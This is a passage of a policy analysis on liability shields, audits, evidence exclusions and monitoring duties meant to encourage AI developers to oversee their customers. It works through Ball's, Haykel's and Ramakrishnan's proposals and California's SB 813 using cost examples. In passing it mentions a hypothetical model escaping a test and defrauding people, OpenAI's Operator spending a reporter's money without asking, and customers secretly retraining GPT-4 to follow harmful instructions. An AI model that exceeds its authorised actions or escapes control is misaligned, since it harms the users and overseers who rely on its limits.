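A law meant to encourage oversight can remove the liability that comes with overseeing, give developers a reason to oversee, or do both. In the earlier worked example, overseeing costs $120,000 for a developer that is liable only if it oversees. Immunity lowers that to $20,000, the cost of the oversight itself, but not overseeing still costs nothing. The law therefore also has to give the developer a reason to spend the $20,000.

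### Immunity in exchange for audits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards for the developers of advanced AI models. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In exchange, it could not be sued in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

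The shield would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people. A private body could withdraw a developer's protection for breaking its standards. If the body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this threat will keep developers away from the most lenient bodies. But the commission may be slow to revoke a licence, because doing so would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

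Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made a call. The comparison is weaker for a developer whose model can recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. Ball also worries that victims will sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese start-up sold the AI agent Manus, which ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball thinks that if Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its part in the harm.

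Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a governance system might encourage, but leaves the private bodies to set the standards. Suppose one of these bodies requires its members to oversee their customers, and its audit costs $30,000. With the $20,000 for oversight, joining then costs a developer $50,000.

| When a developer outside the scheme is liable | Its cheapest choice outside | Would it pay $50,000 to join? |
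|---|---|---|
| Only if it oversees | Do not oversee ($0) | No |
| Either way | Oversee ($120,000) | Yes |
| Never | Do not oversee ($0) | No |
| Only for an unreasonable failure to oversee | Oversee ($20,000) | No |

The scheme doesn't change whether the developer oversees its customers in any of these rows. Where the law discourages oversight most, the developer can already avoid liability by not overseeing, so it doesn't need the scheme's protection. Where the developer is liable whether or not it oversees, it joins the scheme, but it would have overseen its customers anyway.

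Ball's plan does more in the messier case described earlier, in which some victims can win only with the help of the developer's logs. If 20% can win without logs, not overseeing costs the developer $80,000 and overseeing costs $120,000, so outside the scheme it would not oversee. Joining costs $50,000, so it would do better to join and start overseeing. With these numbers, the scheme adds oversight if between 12.5% and 30% of victims could win without logs. Below that range, not overseeing costs less than joining, and above it the developer would oversee even without the scheme.

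Ball would accept weaker versions of the shield, including one with a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the ceiling, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A ceiling would keep some pressure on developers to prevent disasters, but Ball notes that somebody would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

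Another version would replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption for every claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join. The problem of the memo about the toymaker's logs would also return, because a victim trying to overcome the presumption would look for that kind of record.

### What California and Congress did with the idea

California considered a similar trade in SB 813. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill instead offered developers an affirmative defence, which they would have to raise in court, against claims for injury or property damage (Haykel, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025).

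Legislators later rewrote the bill. The version described in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The final version, which concerns independent verification organisations, passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

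The new laws don't require developers to commission an audit, but one of them provides that an audit can help reduce legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This sounds more like treating an audit as evidence of reasonable care than like granting the immunity in the original bill. If courts treat audits that way, a developer with a good audit would be closer to the bottom row of the table, where oversight benefits the developer.

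However, the audit may not cover a developer's customers. The laws define an audit as a check of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so an auditor might not check how a developer supervises toymakers unless a California law requires that supervision. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A developer can use those records to show that it fixed the problems an auditor found, but if it didn't fix them, a victim could use the records against it.

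On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to put parts of the laws into effect about a year early. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the largest AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government would verify. If California required developers to keep the right to shut off their customers' access, they could no longer reduce their liability by giving up that right.

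Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress in 2025. As Haykel describes it, the bill would protect developers from liability for their systems' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system. The professional would be legally responsible for the advice. In return for this protection, a developer would have to publish information about the system's training data, limits and possible failures, and keep it up to date.

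The RISE Act would reduce the penalty for knowing about a flaw, because a developer that disclosed the flaw would keep its protection. But the bill would give the developer no legal reason to check what a hospital does with the system afterwards. The required disclosures might encourage developers to improve accuracy, which the developer in the earlier economic model neglected because doctors couldn't see it. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

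### Objections to these bills and narrower shields

Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, doubts that the private certifiers in the 2025 version of SB 813 would have been strict. They would have depended on developers' fees, so they might have competed by being lenient. An audit could also go out of date within weeks, and the state's attorney general might not have had the expertise to notice. Because joining was voluntary, careless developers could have stayed out.

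Haykel also asks whether the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify a liability shield. OpenAI designed its Operator agent not to make purchases without permission, and an auditor might well have approved those safeguards. But in February 2025, Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking.

One of Haykel's alternatives is to cap the damages a certified developer must pay. In the worked example, suppose the developer is liable whether or not it oversees, but never for more than $2 million. Its expected cost is $80,000 without oversight (4% of $2 million) and $40,000 with it (1% of $2 million, plus $20,000 for the oversight), so it still has a reason to oversee. Full immunity would remove that reason, unless the certificate required oversight.

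An alternative would shield developers only from lawsuits by customers and users who had agreed to use the product. If a child starts a fire after talking to a toy bear that uses the developer's AI, the toymaker could not sue the developer, but a neighbour whose house burned down could. The child's family would be a harder case, because they bought the toy but may have signed nothing with the developer. Because bystanders could still sue, the developer would have some reason to check on the toymaker.

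### An evidence exclusion for AI

Lawmakers could instead adapt the trucking states' evidence exclusions. An AI version might bar courts and agencies from considering a developer's monitoring, audits, safety conditions or power to suspend access when they decide whether a deployer is the developer's agent, or whether the developer is a joint employer of the deployer's workers. Like Tennessee's law, it could cover only measures that the developer used primarily for safety.

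| Route to liability or exclusion | What a state law of this kind would do |
|---|---|
| Agency, as in the Cargill case | Exclude safety audits and shutdown rights, but not other signs of control such as financing |
| Joint employment | Exclude them under that state's law, but not under federal labour law |
| Carelessness in a safety task the developer took on | Nothing |
| Failure to monitor, or to act on a warning | Nothing |
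| Logs and memos that show what the developer knew | Nothing |
| EU product liability | Nothing |
| Exclusion from federal contracts | Nothing |

The clause would help most if victims often argued that developers controlled their customers. Plaintiffs in the recent chatbot lawsuits mostly make other arguments. Adam Raine's parents cite the flags on his messages to show what OpenAI knew, and the bank suing Microsoft says that approving GPT-4o was itself wrong. To protect the companies in those cases, a legislature would have to keep safety records out of evidence altogether. That would also exclude the best evidence against a developer that found a danger and ignored it.

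American courts generally don't let an accident victim use repairs made afterward to prove that the owner had been negligent. A compromise might extend this rule to AI oversight, so that a developer could start monitoring a customer more closely after an incident without appearing to admit that it should have done so earlier. The developer's older memos would still be available to the victim.

Even a well-drafted liability exclusion would only remove a penalty for overseeing other parties' AI systems. Developers would still face no liability for choosing not to oversee them, so the exclusion would work best if courts also held developers liable for unreasonable failures to oversee.

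The drafters could also bar a developer from citing its lack of monitoring as proof that it had no control, so that choosing not to monitor wouldn't help it make that argument in court. The trucking statutes don't clearly do this.

Ball's plan and Haykel's narrower shields take other forms, and it is unclear whether any legislator has proposed an evidence exclusion for AI developers.

### Requiring developers to monitor their customers

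A regulator could also order developers to oversee their customers. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring developers to monitor how customers modify their models, for example by watching for retraining on data about chemical or biological weapons. A developer that detected a prohibited change would have to report it to the regulator, cut off the customer's access, or both. Regulators could require developers to vet customers before allowing major changes, or limit how much computing power customers may use for retraining.

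These duties would cover companies that modify a model but not those that use it unchanged, so they might miss a toymaker that used a standard model. Williams and colleagues also admit that verifiable examples of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

They see three main drawbacks:

- The regulator might have no power to act directly against a customer that made a model dangerous. A developer might also use a separate subsidiary to do retraining that the rules forbid the developer itself to do.
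- Developers might ban useful modifications to be safe, gain more power over their customers, or store private conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring.
- The duties might not work. Many are impractical for open weights, and even through an API, researchers have shown that a customer can secretly retrain GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions.

The difficulty with open weights could also affect how developers release their models. If monitoring is compulsory for a model behind an API but impossible for a published one, a developer can avoid the requirement by publishing. Regulators could respond by requiring stronger safeguards before publication. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers consider how others might modify a model when they first assess its risks, however they plan to release it.

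A duty to monitor other parties' AI systems gives developers a reason to oversee them, but may leave in place the liability that discourages oversight. If a developer is liable only when it oversees, the expected fine for not overseeing would have to exceed $120,000 before oversight became cheaper. If an evidence exclusion removed that liability, an expected fine of just over $20,000 would be enough. Protection from liability could therefore make a duty backed by a modest fine much more effective.

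### When a safety rule for customers backfires

Some lawmakers may prefer to regulate only the companies that turn models into products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how that can make products less safe. In their basic model, a developer first pays to make an AI model safer. A deployer can then pay to improve it further, and the two share revenue that rises with the product's final safety. Each extra improvement costs more than the one before.

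The table shows outcomes under different minimum levels of safety, assuming they split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue parameter in the model is 1.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

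Under the weak rule for deployers, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the deployer will have to reach 0.40. The deployer then does only what the rule requires, so the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect in their basic model whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A rule can't reduce safety in this way if it requires at least the level the companies would have reached without it.

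If a rule sets suitable minimums for what the developer and the deployer each spend on safety, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more. Without the rule, they could agree to spend that much, but the deployer would gain by breaking the agreement once the developer had spent its money. The rule lets each company rely on the other to spend the minimum.

The model doesn't include lawsuits or monitoring, and it assumes that buyers pay more for safety and that companies always obey the regulator. Its results come from equations, not data on real companies. Still, it suggests that a rule requiring only toymakers to test their products could lead a developer to spend less on making its AI model safe for children.

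### Extra damages for developers that did not look

Ramakrishnan proposes financial penalties to discourage developers from remaining ignorant of risks. A developer that lost a tort case would pay extra damages, to the victim or the government, if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also pay extra if it had not periodically hired competent, independent experts to investigate the risks. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts.

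Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer after a catastrophe if it lacked a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. A developer that asked new customers almost nothing could then no longer defend itself by citing common practice, because one careful competitor would be enough to show that a check was possible. The penalty would not cover smaller harms, such as a toy injuring one child.

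Extra damages help only if victims can win. Suppose again that 20% of victims can win without the developer's logs, so that not investigating costs the developer $80,000. If courts tripled the damages for failing to investigate, that cost would rise to $240,000, and the developer would spend $120,000 to investigate instead. But if only 5% could win without logs, tripling would raise the cost of not investigating from $20,000 to $60,000, which is still less than the cost of investigating. And if developers are liable only when they oversee, a developer that never oversees pays nothing, even with tripled damages.

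Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can solve the problem, partly because a developer can't pay for the largest disasters. A company that already faces ruin has little to lose from extra damages. It might even take bigger risks while the case is in court, hoping to earn enough to survive. Personal liability gives directors something to lose, but few of them could pay for a catastrophe either.

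Outside investigators may not be fully independent of the AI companies. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading companies founded and largely staff many of the outside groups that test advanced models. Some may still own shares in those companies, and the groups need the companies' permission to test. Ball's private bodies would have a similar problem. Ball suggests making their staff sell such shares, or limiting how many staff can come from the industry. The regulation Ramakrishnan prefers would go further by making independent checks compulsory.

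### The case for leaving developers exposed

Other lawmakers want to make it easier to sue developers. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Like the RISE Act, it does not appear to have become law. A developer could be liable for a defective system whether or not it monitored its customers, so it would usually have some reason to monitor them. But victims would still need to prove what caused their injuries, and a developer's logs could help them prove it.

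The AI LEAD Act is closer to the view that developers need no special protection. Ball argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that companies and their customers could divide many AI risks by contract. A reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. If the law protects a careless developer, the bystander bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily.

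Ball objects to lawsuits partly on practical grounds, citing estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with 85% under a federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. The reader replied that high legal costs also hurt victims, probably more than they hurt an AI company. These costs are a reason to make lawsuits cheaper or to compensate victims in another way, but a weak reason to protect a developer that failed to take reasonable care.
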